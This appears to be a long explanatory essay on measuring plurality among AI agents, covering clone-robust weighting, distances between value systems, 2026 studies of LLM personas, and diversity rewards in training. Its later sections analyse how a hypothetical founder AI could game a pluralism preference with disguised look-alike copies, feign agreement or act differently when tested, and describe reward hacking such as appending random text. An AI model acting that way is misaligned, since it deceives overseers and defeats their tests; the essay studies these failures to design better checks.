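Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that fairness conflicts with the simpler rule that a cluster of near-copies should always have the weight a single member would have in its place. Suppose there are three near-copies and one distant agent, and the cluster gets half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the rule applies again inside the cluster, so the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. These shares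 stay the same however small the cluster becomes, so agents that are almost impossible to tell apart would have very different weights. Locality is a weaker requirement that avoids this result because it lets weight shift within the neighborhood.

Berriaud and colleagues calculate agents' weights at every cut-off from 0 to a maximum, α (alpha), and average the results. At each cut-off, they link every pair of agents that are at least that close. Two agents belong to the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other agents. The class-uniform rule then gives every class an equal share of the weight and divides that share equally among its members.

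For example, take three agents with settings of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and a fourth at 0.5, and let α be 0.4. At any cut-off below 0.02, all four agents are in separate classes, and each gets a weight of 1/4. At any cut-off from 0.02 to 0.4, the three near-copies form one class, so the agent at 0.5 gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/6. Cut-offs below 0.02 make up 5 percent of the range, so the overall weight of the agent at 0.5 is 0.05 × 1/4 + 0.95 × 1/2, or about 49 percent.

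If 97 more agents are added between 0.98 and 1, giving each agent one vote would leave the agent at 0.5 with a share of less than 1 percent. Under the averaged rule, it keeps at least 47.5 percent, because the hundred near-copies still form one class at every cut-off of 0.02 or more, as would a million in the same range.

In general, Berriaud and colleagues prove that the total weight of an agent and its near-copies has a limit that doesn't depend on how many near-copies there are. If the averaging treats all cut-offs equally, the limit is

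weight already held nearby + 2n²ρ/α

where n is the number of agents before the copying, ρ (rho) is the greatest distance between the original and any of its near-copies, and "nearby" means within α under the class-uniform rule. The limit can be loose. If a population of two agents, at 1 and 0.5, gains 99 near-copies of the first within 0.02 of it, the formula allows them and the original up to 90 percent, although their actual share is at most 52.5 percent.

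Berriaud and Wattenhofer's earlier method gives almost the same answer. It treats every point in the space as a voter, who divides one vote equally among the agents within some radius. With a radius of 0.1, the agent at 0.5 attracts voters along a stretch of 0.2. The stretches around the three near-copies overlap so much that together they cover only 0.22. The agent at 0.5 therefore gets 0.2/0.42, or about 48 percent, and adding agents between 0.98 and 1 doesn't change that share, because they attract no new voters. This method works only in ordinary Euclidean space and is very hard to calculate exactly for large groups, so the method that averages over cut-offs is more useful.

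Berriaud and colleagues tested their weighting on an invented feed of 26 posts, to which an attacker added 20 variants of one post. With equal weights, the variants took up nearly half the feed. With clone-robust weights, their share fell to about that of a few independent posts, but six similar posts by independent users also lost weight. Any protection of this kind penalizes both sincere agreement and coordinated copying if they look alike on the chosen measure.

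Clone-robust weights face a serious objection when they are used for votes among people. A million farmers who want the same law have a million claims to be heard, and it would be unfair to give them one farmer's share because they agree. The objection is weaker if the aim is to measure plurality, or to stop one agent from gaining power by copying itself. An attacker can also get around the weighting by spacing its agents just far enough apart that each counts as separate. If the weights applied to posts in an argument, the attacker would at least have to write some that really differ, but in a family of value systems it only has to change one setting.

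### Three distances

The distance between two value systems must be chosen separately from the effective number and the weighting. Berriaud and Wattenhofer say this choice is outside their framework, and Berriaud and colleagues ask only that people make it openly and agree on it. The prioritarian family has at least three candidate distances, and they give very different results.

The easiest distance to calculate between two agents is the difference between their settings. By this measure, the agent at 0.5 is about as far from the founder as from an agent near 0. But the same agents can be labeled in other ways. An engineer could record how many times as much weight each agent gives to a small gain for the person at 1 as to the same gain for the person at 100. This ratio is 1 for the founder, 10 for the agent at 0.5 and about 100 for the agent near 0. Measured by the difference in this ratio,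 the agent at 0.5 is 9 from the founder and about 90 from the agent near 0.

Whether a chain of small steps reaches a rival can depend on how the agents are labeled. Suppose an agent adds up welfare but subtracts a penalty P for each promise it breaks. Raising P by 1 at a time never produces agent 6, which would not break a promise for any amount of welfare. But if the engineer labels each agent with P/(1 + P), the founder is at 0, agent 6 is at 1, and a hundred equal steps lead from one to the other. The last step covers every penalty above 99.

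A better measure is how often two agents disagree in everyday choices, which is close to what EPIC and STARC measure for reward functions. Suppose an inspector offers a choice between (100, 1) and an equal level drawn at random between 1 and 100. The founder disagrees with the agent at 0.99 on about 0.3 percent of the offers, and with the agent at 0.5 on about 20 percent. Relabeling the agents doesn't change these figures.

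How different two agents' values look depends on the world they are in. If two people have welfare of 51 and 50, the agent at 0.5 finds an equal level of about 50.499 just as good, while the founder's figure is 50.5. In a society of near-equals, the agent and the founder would hardly ever disagree about such offers. An inspector who watched them there would put them at almost the same point, and would be surprised by how much they disagreed if they later governed a very unequal place.

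The remaining candidate is the difference between the futures the agents would build if they had the power. A tiny difference in settings can lead to very different futures, because a powerful agent searches a huge range of possibilities for the one it likes best, and two agents that rank ordinary options alike may have very different favorites in that range.

Suppose an agent controls all the resources in a world with a fixed number of people, and a person with r units of resources has a welfare of r^1.005. Doubling someone's resources then multiplies their welfare by about 2.007, so the founder gets the largest total by giving everything to one person. The agent at 0.99 adds up r^(1.005 × 0.99), or about r^0.995. Since this power is below 1, each extra unit a person receives adds less to the agent's total than the one before, and the agent divides everything equally, even though its setting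 differs from the founder's by only 0.01.

We can also measure how much each agent would lose in the other's future. Equal division is worth N^(−0.005) times as much as the best outcome by the founder's standards, and the founder's future is worth almost the same fraction of the best outcome by the standards of the agent at 0.99.

| Number of people | Value of each agent's future by the other's standards |
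|---|---|
| 100 | 98% |
| 10 billion | 89% |
| 10⁸⁰ | about 40% |

With 10 billion people, the two futures look completely different, yet each agent would consider the other's future nearly nine-tenths as good as its own. The loss becomes large only at enormous scales, such as 10⁸⁰ (roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe), or when the settings differ more. If the agents' settings are 1 and 0.9 and a person's welfare is r^1.05, 10 billion people are enough to reduce the value to about 32 percent by the founder's standards.

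A small difference between two value systems is safe if their ratings of every outcome, on a common scale, differ by at most a small amount. Choosing the outcome that one system rates highest then loses at most twice that amount by the other's ratings. People who fear that a slightly wrong value system would ruin the future must therefore expect its ratings to be far from the right ones for some outcomes, probably extreme ones that nobody meets in daily life. As the example shows, a small difference in settings can easily have this effect, but it doesn't always. Agents that optimize less aggressively, or have to share power, may also never reach the outcomes where they disagree most.

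Which of these distances to use should depend on why someone wants plurality. Everyday disagreements matter most for bargaining over today's laws. Someone who wants protection against moral error in the distant future should compare the futures the agents would build. Differences between settings are useful mainly to the engineer who makes the agents.

The value that each agent puts on the other's future can also serve as a similarity score. Leinster and Cobbold's formula doesn't require the two agents' scores for each other to match exactly. With these scores, a population divided equally between the founder and the agent at 0.99 has an effective number of 1.01 if they are dividing resources among a hundred people, 1.06 for 10 billion people, and about 1.43 for 10⁸⁰.

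## What tests of AI personas show

Anyone who wanted a thousand agents today would probably take one language model and tell it to answer as a nurse, a soldier, a devout grandmother and so on, rather than adjust a number in a formula. Several studies from 2026 found that these characters do change which opinions a model expresses. This is evidence against the simplest skeptical view, that all thousand agents would be like agent 2, the founder's joke-telling copy, with different voices but the same opinions. The studies give much weaker evidence that the characters have different values.

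### One model, twenty characters

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 questions from real chatbot conversations to seven models from seven developers. People could reasonably disagree about the questions, which included what is wrong with capitalism and why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Several of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and Yao turned off extended reasoning in three of them, so stronger models might behave differently.

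Yao wrote twenty characters and described each at four levels of detail, with a fifth condition that had no character at all:

- None: the model has only the instruction to be a helpful assistant.
- Role: one sentence gives an occupation, such as elementary school teacher.
- Basic: the teacher becomes Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta.
- Mid: about 60 words add her education, income, marriage, religion and politics.
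- Pro: a life story of about 150 words adds her experiences, values and worries.

The models also answered in three formats. In the simplest, each character answered a question once. In an interview, the character answered and then was asked the same follow-up question twice, "What else do you think about this topic?" In a discussion, five characters spoke over three rounds and could read what the others had said.

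Style could easily distort a comparison of these answers, because discussions are full of remarks like "I agree with Sarah". Yao therefore had a language model list every claim in each answer that somebody could agree or disagree with, leaving out bare facts, practical instructions, empty hedges and self-descriptions such as "As a teacher, my focus is...". Yao checked 398 of the listed claims by hand and accepted 98.2 percent as opinions. When a different model did the same task on a fifth of the questions, the experimental conditions ranked in almost the same order.

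Another program converted each opinion into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together. The distance between two opinions is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Yao's main measure is the average distance over all pairs of opinions about the same question. The study also reports the Vendi score, an effective number for a collection of texts. The table shows averages over the six models that completed every condition.

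| Form | None | Role | Basic | Mid | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.667 | 0.684 |
| Interview | 0.655 | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| Discussion | 0.642 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.717 |

### What made the opinions more varied

For single answers, a one-sentence occupation produced nearly four-fifths of the gain that a full life story produced over no character. Yao also took the share of questions on which one condition gave more varied opinions than another and subtracted the share on which it gave less varied ones. The resulting effect is 1 when opinions are more varied on every question. The occupation's effect was at least 0.62 in all seven models and 1 in two of them.

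Adding a name, age, race, gender and city made opinions less varied in three models, with effects of 0.60 to 0.72 in favor of the bare occupation. It made them more varied in two models (0.42 and 0.46) and had no reliable effect in the other two. Adding education, income, religion and politics then changed the average distance by only 0.004, which is surprising because religion and politics might be expected to matter most for questions like these. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a broad range of associations, while demographic details push the model toward a stereotype. Adding the life story increased variety again in all seven models, though usually by less than the occupation had.

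Simpler methods increased the average distance less than assigning an occupation, which added between 0.028 and 0.085. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 0.004, and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015. Assigning one of five personalities, such as "skeptical, independent-minded", worked better but added only about 37 percent as much as an occupation.

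The form of the conversation mattered too. Yao grouped similar opinions into clusters and compared interviews with discussions among the same five characters. On average, about 79 percent of the clusters in one had no close match in the other. Yao also randomly split in half the answers the same model gave without playing a character, and about 29 percent of the clusters were unmatched, so Yao attributes the remaining 50 points to the form of interaction. That may be an overestimate, because opinions from characters are more scattered, so two runs of the same discussion would probably leave more than 29 percent unmatched.

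Characters who could hear one another also lost some of their variety. After Yao corrected for the number of opinions, the full life stories increased the number of clusters by 82 percent in interviews and 46 percent in single answers, but only 15 percent in discussions. Telling the characters to disagree produced many more opinions, but the opinions were no further apart.

### Opinions or only voices

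In every model Yao tested, opinions were further apart with an occupation than without one, even after the style was removed from the answers. If characters changed only a model's voice, removing the style should have removed most of that difference. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which agents on a simulated social network all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. When the researchers gave the agents richer characters, their posts varied more in stance but not in wording, which is the opposite of what the skeptic would predict.

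However, a set of varied opinions needn't come from people with varied values. In the first column of the table, a model with no character went from 0.603 to 0.655 just from being asked twice for other opinions. That is about four-fifths of the gain from giving it occupations. The increase came from collecting more of the opinions the model could already produce, since its values didn't change between the first answer and the third.

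AI personas may often voice different opinions while holding the same values. Asked about the retirement age, a teacher might mention tired colleagues and a bricklayer might mention his knees. Each could readily accept the other's point, and they could agree on the right age and on how to weigh the reasons for it. Their opinions would be far apart in the embedding space even though they shared one value system.

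Being able to tell characters apart is also poor evidence that their values differ. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, studied Moltbook, a site like Reddit on which AI agents post and comment. They sorted 41,300 posts into five types, built a character from each type and had the five characters discuss how much autonomy agents should have. They could trace a message to the right character 75 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. That accuracy doesn't establish that the characters held different values, since an observer could also trace agent 2's messages by looking for jokes.

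### Characters with assigned values

Yao's characters had jobs and life stories, so it is hard to say which opinions they should have expressed. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) assigned values directly in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They based each character on one of about 1,200 real respondents to the World Values Survey, giving a language model the respondent's background and a position on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing self-expression. Each character also had a randomly chosen manner of arguing. Pairs of characters then held about 3,900 conversations on topics such as unions, tuition and water limits for farmers, and each character kept a summary of its past conversations.

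Another model read the conversations and judged which values each character expressed. The strict standard required a character to lean clearly toward its assigned values in its first two conversations. Only 44 percent of the characters played by GPT-4o met it, as did 45 percent of those played by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 percent of those played by Gemma 4 E4B, a small model. After that, only 2 to 6 percent of the characters drifted over the rest of their conversations.

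Stability alone doesn't show that a character has the values it was assigned, because a model that ignored its instructions and always expressed its own default values would also drift very little. The final positions suggest that something like this happened to some characters. About 10 percent of the characters should have been both traditional and focused on survival, but the judge put 18 percent in that group for GPT-4o, 37 percent for Gemini and 39 percent for Gemma. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 20 percent to 13, 8 and 7 percent, respectively. The characters didn't all become one type, though, and some combinations of values that were rare among the real respondents became more common.

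A persuasive manner was the strongest predictor that a character would not express its assigned values. It multiplied the odds of this by about 5 for GPT-4o and by about 3.3 for the other two models. Atif and colleagues conjecture that when a model argues persuasively, it defaults to the arguments its training has made most natural. If they are right, a persuasive manner can make characters with different assigned values express similar ones.

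Personal details also seemed to make characters harder for the models to play. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic background and gave 82 characters only their values, strict success rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Gemini, but only to 39 percent for Gemma. The rise may be partly due to the sample, which covered every combination of values evenly and so probably included fewer of the moderate characters that the models found hard to play. Still, the result fits Yao's finding that demographic detail often reduces variety. A founder that wants its agents to hold certain values should probably describe those values and leave out their demographic background.

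These percentages depend on an AI judge, and Atif and colleagues treat them as approximate. They chose this judge because human readers agreed with it more than with the alternative. The gap between frequent early failure and rare later drift is large enough that it would remain even if the judge made many mistakes.

### Style and content compared with people

Atif and colleagues also compared their conversations with recorded discussions between people. They measured style by how often each speaker did things such as asking questions or agreeing, and content by the embeddings of what the speaker said. Speakers played by GPT-4o were more alike in style than the human speakers, with an average similarity of 0.86. In content, all three models had an average similarity below 0.6, compared with 0.73 for the human speakers. So the models' characters often sounded more alike than people did while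 saying more varied things, though Gemma's characters varied more in style than the human speakers.

These results look like the reverse of the skeptic's picture, in which the voices vary and the content doesn't, partly because the characters had not all discussed the same subjects. Farmers talked about water and prices, and students about tuition and mental health, so their content would have differed even if they had shared every value. When the researchers compared conversations on the same topic, similarity in content rose above 0.75 for both GPT-4o and the human speakers. Gemma's similarity was lower, at 0.63. For GPT-4o, much of the apparent variety in content came from the choice of topics.

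### Groups that deliberate

A survey avoids this problem because everyone responds to the same statements. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used surveys from twelve citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public had discussed matters such as climate policy, health care and the future of a bridge. Groups of five AI agents took the same survey as the citizens, rating considerations and ranking policies, then discussed the issue for two rounds and took the survey again. Flechtner analyzed 1,980 runs, a third of which left out the discussion to show how much the answers changed without it.

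The AI discussions scored almost as well as human ones for respect, justification and engagement with other speakers. But the agents' survey answers were much closer together at the start, with an average distance of about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for the citizens. Discussion reduced the citizens' average distance slightly, by 1.2, and increased the agents' by 0.3 to 0.4. According to Flechtner, agents who seemed to diverge in the transcripts were usually developing different parts of a shared position.

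Flechtner also used an index of how well people's reasoning fits together. It is high when pairs of people agree about the policies to the same extent that they agree about the considerations, so a group can score well without reaching a consensus. The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by 0.029 in the AI groups that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The AI groups improved most on practical questions like the bridge, but got worse on some ethically contested ones, such as a proposal about begging in Uppsala.

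Most of these groups were one model answering five times under the same instructions, so their similarity is hardly surprising. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents characters based on five clusters of real assembly members. The average starting distance rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that characters can change a model's stance, because it comes from ratings and rankings of fixed statements rather than free text. The excess over the human figure may be partly artificial, because five characters drawn from five different clusters are bound to disagree more than five citizens picked at random, some of whom would belong to the same cluster.

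After discussion, both citizens (by 0.077) and AI characters (by 0.066) agreed more about the considerations. Citizens also came to agree more about the policies (by 0.104), but the characters' agreement about policies did not change. Flechtner takes this as a sign that the characters were not really deliberating. Someone who wants lasting plurality could read it more favorably, since the characters heard the other side, granted some of its points and kept their positions. But the pilot covered only three topics and two models. Also, if an agent's instructions still describe its character during the second survey, it may keep its position just because it reads that description again.

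### Models from different developers

If characters are an unreliable source of plurality, the founder might use models from several companies instead. Flechtner's experiment included groups in which each agent came from a different developer. Their average starting distance was about 9.5, higher than the 6.5 for typical AI groups but only half the human figure. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that American and Chinese models have almost identical value profiles.

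Yao cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, as evidence that different models converge on similar viewpoints. Yao's own results don't test this, because they measure variety only within each model. Flechtner's mixed groups test the claim more directly and support a moderate version of it. In those experiments, changing the developer added some variety, but far less than changing the character did.

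The same shortage of variety appears in attempts to imitate human populations. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 such studies. Fourteen compared their results with human data, but only nine of those checked how widely behavior varied, and most of the nine found less variation than among people. For example, in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 picked the most popular human answers of 33, 50 and 66 but seldom chose the numbers in between. A researcher who looked only at the average would have judged the imitation good. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how much agents' behavior varies, rather than assume it varies because the assigned characters do.

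### What the measures miss

Embeddings are good at detecting a text's subject but often poor at detecting which side it takes. "The state should raise the retirement age" and "The state should not raise the retirement age" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their embeddings may be close together. A remark about pets in retirement homes would probably be further from both. The average distance between embeddings can therefore miss a direct conflict of values and register a change of subject as diversity.

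Yao's printed examples illustrate the second error. Without a character, the model attributed men's discomfort with assertive women to socialization and insecurity. When it played the teacher with a full life story, it recalled girls who speak up in class and get called bossy. The measure rightly counts these as different opinions. But all the printed answers treat the discomfort as something for the men to overcome, an assumption the question's wording encouraged.

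Human readers did not always see the variety that the embeddings showed. Yao asked 27 people to compare pairs of answers without telling them how the model had produced each one. They judged the answer produced with a full life story to be broader 27 percent of the time and the answer produced with only an occupation 44 percent of the time, although in most models the embeddings had shown slightly more variety with life stories. Yao had told the readers not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint, which may explain the difference. The readers' judgments cast some doubt on the embedding results but do not refute them, because the readers often disagreed with one another and compared single answers rather than whole collections.

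Even a perfect measure of opinions would not measure values, because stating an opinion requires no sacrifice and doesn't show what an agent would give up for it. Atif and colleagues cite earlier work by Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found that models often state values that don't match the choices they make in concrete situations.

Choices can also depend on details that have nothing to do with values. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with a partner who betrayed them up to 30 percent of the time, and another in which models refused to cooperate again after a betrayal. The studies used different models, games and instructions, and any of these could explain the conflicting results. A researcher who ran only one game could easily mistake an effect of the setup for a stable attitude toward forgiveness.

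### A test with real trade-offs

Suppose one model plays both the founder and agent 6, the promise-keeper, and an inspector wants to know whether the two characters differ in their values or only in how they talk. A better test would look at their choices and check whether the characters still differ when the setting changes.

She could start with paired dilemmas, two versions of a case that differ in one morally relevant feature. In both versions, keeping a borrowed boat for another hour would save ten people. In one, the character has promised to return the boat by noon, and in the other it has only said it might. The founder should keep the boat both times. Agent 6 should return it when it has promised and may keep it when it hasn't. A character that merely talks about honor will make the same choice in both versions, whatever it says about them.

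The inspector could then change the number of lives to find where each character switches. This would reveal the weights that a list of opinions leaves out, and distinguish an agent that values promises highly from one that would never break them. Some dilemmas should be ones where the model without a character has a clear preference that the character ought to go against. Otherwise a character could pass just by expressing the model's defaults.

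She should repeat each pair in many framings. She could replace the boat with a deposit, a contract or a place in a queue, reverse the order of the options, or ask for advice instead of a decision. Some versions should require the character to give something up, such as part of a limited budget, because a character may stick to its values in conversation but abandon them when it acts.

After that, the inspector should give the character the best arguments against its choice and pose the same dilemma in a new setting. A character that changes its mind may still have values, since thoughtful people also change their minds. The inspector would learn more by presenting arguments for both sides, in different orders. If a character always agrees with whichever argument came last, it has no stable view on the matter. If every character ends up with the answer the model first gave without a character,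 their differences were probably superficial.

The inspector needs a baseline to interpret any of these results. Suppose a character changes 4 answers when it retakes a test of 40 dilemmas, and giving it a new name and voice changes 5. If a teacher and a bricklayer then differ on 6, she has almost no evidence that they hold different value systems, however different they sound. If the founder and agent 6 differ on 18, and nearly all of those dilemmas involve promises, she has good evidence that their value systems differ. She could also give the dilemmas to a group of people to see how much they normally disagree.

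Such a test would compare verdicts, so it would distinguish the obedient agent 5 from the founder only if some of the dilemmas changed the authority's commands. It could also fail if the model recognized the test and behaved differently in ordinary work. The inspector should hide some of the dilemmas among routine tasks, so that nothing shows the model that its handling of promises is being tested.

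## Whether an AI could satisfy a pluralism preference with look-alikes

An inspector can use tests to find out what the founder has made, but not what it will try to make. That depends partly on exactly what its pluralism preference is for. The founder also wants the largest sum of welfare, so among the populations that satisfy the preference equally well, it will pick the one with the most total welfare.

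### Four versions of the preference

The simplest version is a preference for a large number of agents, regardless of what they value, so the founder can satisfy it with copies of itself. Each copy spends its share of the resources as the founder would have, so the founder gives up only the computing resources needed to run a thousand programs.

The preference might instead be for many agents that an observer can tell apart, regardless of how much they differ. If the observer only talks to them, a thousand agents can all be copies like agent 2, the one that tells jokes, with different names and voices. An observer who compares their verdicts is only slightly harder to satisfy. Ten far-fetched puzzles with two possible answers each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough to give every agent a different set of answers.

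A diversity score, such as the effective number, takes the size of the differences between agents into account, but it can leave out what is at stake in each disagreement. Suppose an inspector calculates it from 1,000 dilemmas with two options each, and treats two agents as wholly dissimilar if they agree only half the time, as coin-tossers would. Suppose also that in each dilemma one option yields 100 units of welfare and the other 99.9. The founder can arrange the verdicts so that any two agents disagree about exactly half of the dilemmas, which gives the highest possible effective number, 1,000. An agent that picks the worse option half the time still loses an average of only 0.05 units per dilemma, or 0.05 percent.

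The last version requires value systems that reject the founder's own to hold, say, half of all resources. If an agent's stated reasons are enough to count as rejection, the founder can give half to agents like agent 5, who care about obedience but produce the same welfare. A stricter rule might count a system as rejecting the founder's values only if it would produce at most 90 percent as much welfare from the same resources. The founder would then create agents that produce exactly 90 percent, and would lose 5 percent of total welfare. These agents could all share one value system, because the rule doesn't require them to differ from each other. The founder could also hand over the half of the resources it has least use for, or keep the power to take them back.

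Requiring all four versions at once would not reliably exclude look-alikes. A thousand agents with different voices and different verdicts on near-ties would pass every version except the one about resources. If half of them also obeyed an authority that commanded actions producing almost the greatest welfare, they would pass a lenient form of the resource version too.

### Why look-alikes might be the expected result

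Suppose real rivals would produce half as much welfare from a given amount of resources as the founder would. Giving them half of everything would reduce total welfare by 25 percent, which is 500 times the loss when the founder's agents disagree only about near-ties. If the founder's pluralism preference gives the rivals and the look-alikes the same score, even a slight concern for welfare is enough to make it choose the look-alikes. It would make the same choice even if it cared a million times more about the score than about welfare, because the scores are equal.

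Real rivals can also outvote the founder, form alliances against it and undo its projects. Some of them won't be pluralists, so a founder that creates them may end up with fewer value systems than it started with. Look-alikes pose few of these risks, at least until they begin to change.

The founder could create look-alikes without intending to deceive anyone. If it searches for new agents by making small changes to itself and stops when the score is high enough, it will probably find look-alikes first.

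### An agent that values plurality itself

This argument assumes that the founder wants a high score. If it instead wants many value systems to exist, a thousand disguised copies give it only one, and it knows this because it made them. By its own standards, it would gain nothing from the copies, however easy they were to make.

This is a good reply, but it depends on how the founder acquired its preference. Trainers can't reward plurality directly, only populations that look plural to them or that a program classifies as plural. An AI trained this way might come to value plurality or whatever impresses its trainers. Both preferences lead to the same behavior until the AI can make convincing look-alikes, so good behavior in training is weak evidence of which one it has.

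An inspector could offer the founder a better measure of plurality that would lower its current population's score. A founder that values plurality should welcome the change, and might point out flaws in the old measure without being asked. One that values the old score has a reason to resist, but it might realize what the inspector is testing and pretend to agree. Agreement therefore would not establish that the founder values plurality.

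Even a founder that starts with a sincere preference for pluralism might revise its concept of difference. At first it thinks that agents 1 and 2 share its value system. After long reflection, it might decide that no two minds with different experiences ever value quite the same things, so its copies already count as plural. Or it might decide that only reasons matter, so a thousand justifications for the same votes are a thousand value systems. Philosophers have defended premises close to both conclusions, so neither is obviously confused. But the founder's concern for welfare gives it a motive to stop reflecting once it reaches a definition that is easy to satisfy, much as people sometimes check an argument less carefully because they like its conclusion.

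Trainers could reduce this danger by aiming for a preference that requires plurality on several tests at once, including tests of high-stakes verdicts. The founder would then have to revise all of the tests before a population of copies could satisfy the preference.

### Robots rewarded for being different

There is little direct evidence about what an AI with a pluralism preference would build. The closest evidence comes from programs trained to maximize a measure of diversity.

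Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots without giving them a task. At the start of each trial, a robot received a random label. A second program, the discriminator, tried to guess the label from the states the robot visited, such as its position and the angles of its joints. The robot's reward was

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label z after seeing state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With 50 equally likely labels, the reward is 0 if the discriminator has no idea and log 50, or about 3.9, if it is certain. This is close to a preference for agents that an observer can tell apart. The researchers even left out actions that an outside observer couldn't see, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move.

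Once the discriminator can tell a robot's behaviors apart with certainty, the robot earns no more reward for making them more different. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that a slight difference can make two behaviors distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. This is especially likely when the discriminator is a neural network because, as *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) points out, a network can easily detect minor numerical differences. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore also rewarded the robots for acting as randomly as possible, so that behaviors had to be further apart to remain recognizable. Their robots learned to run, hop and do flips.

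The remedy did not always work. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, tested a version with a continuous range of labels on a simulated robot called Ant. The robot learned to hold different poses on the spot rather than to travel, because poses are easier to learn and the discriminator could identify the label from the joint angles.

Their own method learns a map of the robot's possible states and rewards the robot for moving across the map in the direction its label specifies. The method never lets the map distance between two states exceed the real distance, so the robot can cover a long distance on the map only by making a large change to its actual state.

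That solution also had a loophole. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that a robot arm could earn the reward by moving itself around without moving the object next to it, because the measure treated both kinds of movement alike. They instead measured each change by how improbable it was, given what the robot could already do. Familiar movements then earned less reward, and the arm learned to push the object.

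In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) call the choice of distance critical and use a different one, the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. This distance doesn't depend on how a camera or an engineer represents the states, and it let robots learn to move in many directions from camera images alone.

Researchers in this field have made progress by finding the easy way to score well on each measure and then designing a measure that excludes it. For value systems, the nearest equivalent to counting steps may be to compare the futures that agents would build, which doesn't depend on how an engineer labels their settings. Anyone who watches a robot strike poses can see that something has gone wrong, but a thousand agents with the same values may look like a success if they argue in different voices.

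### Language models rewarded for being different

Training a language model on quality ratings often makes its answers more alike, so several teams have added a reward for diversity. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding an answer for four-word sequences that appeared in none of the model's other answers to the same prompt. On competition mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty.

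They got better results with a classifier trained on human judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing. On a benchmark of open-ended prompts, one model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before this training, 2.28 after training for quality alone, 3.59 with the reward for new word sequences, and 5.49 with the classifier. The comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage, because it was trained on human judgments collected for that same benchmark.

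The answers did become more useful. When the researchers asked a larger model for one shop that sells leather wallets, its answer was Amazon all four times. After training, its answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. This is real variety in recommendations, but it isn't evidence of different value systems.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, found that rewarding a model for the average distance between its answers led it to name mostly two cities when asked to recommend one to visit. Two groups of near-identical answers can have a high average distance if the groups are far enough apart.

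They solved this by using the determinant of a table of similarities between the answers. The determinant measures the volume the answers span in the embedding space, which shrinks toward zero when answers are redundant. To keep training stable, they added 1 to each entry on the table's diagonal. The table below compares the two scores for four answers, using a distance that is 0 for identical answers, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites.

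| Four answers | Average distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |
| Two identical answers, and two copies of their exact opposite | 1.33 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues saw another trick when the reward for quality depended only on whether a math answer was correct. The model learned to give the right answer and then add random text, which made its responses more diverse. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions. A model could still add random text to a correct answer, but the cap limits how much it can gain.

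*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) comes closest to the founder's situation, because it trains one model to play six roles that compete to be different. The roles are numbered and have no assigned personalities. The method rewards each answer for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, so two roles that say the same thing gain nothing when a third says something very different. An answer receives this reward only if a separate model rates it above a threshold based on the original model's answers. The method also penalizes excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role's label, which would distinguish an answer in name only.

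When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. Nothing suggests that the roles have values that explain their choices, and the model returns to its standard behavior when its instructions omit the role number.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied long conversations between copies of a model. The models kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to their opening remarks. More randomness in choosing words could make this worse. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied one model's vocabulary by about 36, while the average distance between its later remarks and its opening ones fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

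Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention, and only training with a diversity reward significantly increased the distance between separate conversations. But when they read the transcripts, they found that each conversation had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. They tested one version of this training on one small model, so other versions might work better. *Forty Shades of Blue* shows that a diversity reward can produce coherent answers when combined with quality checks, at least for single questions.

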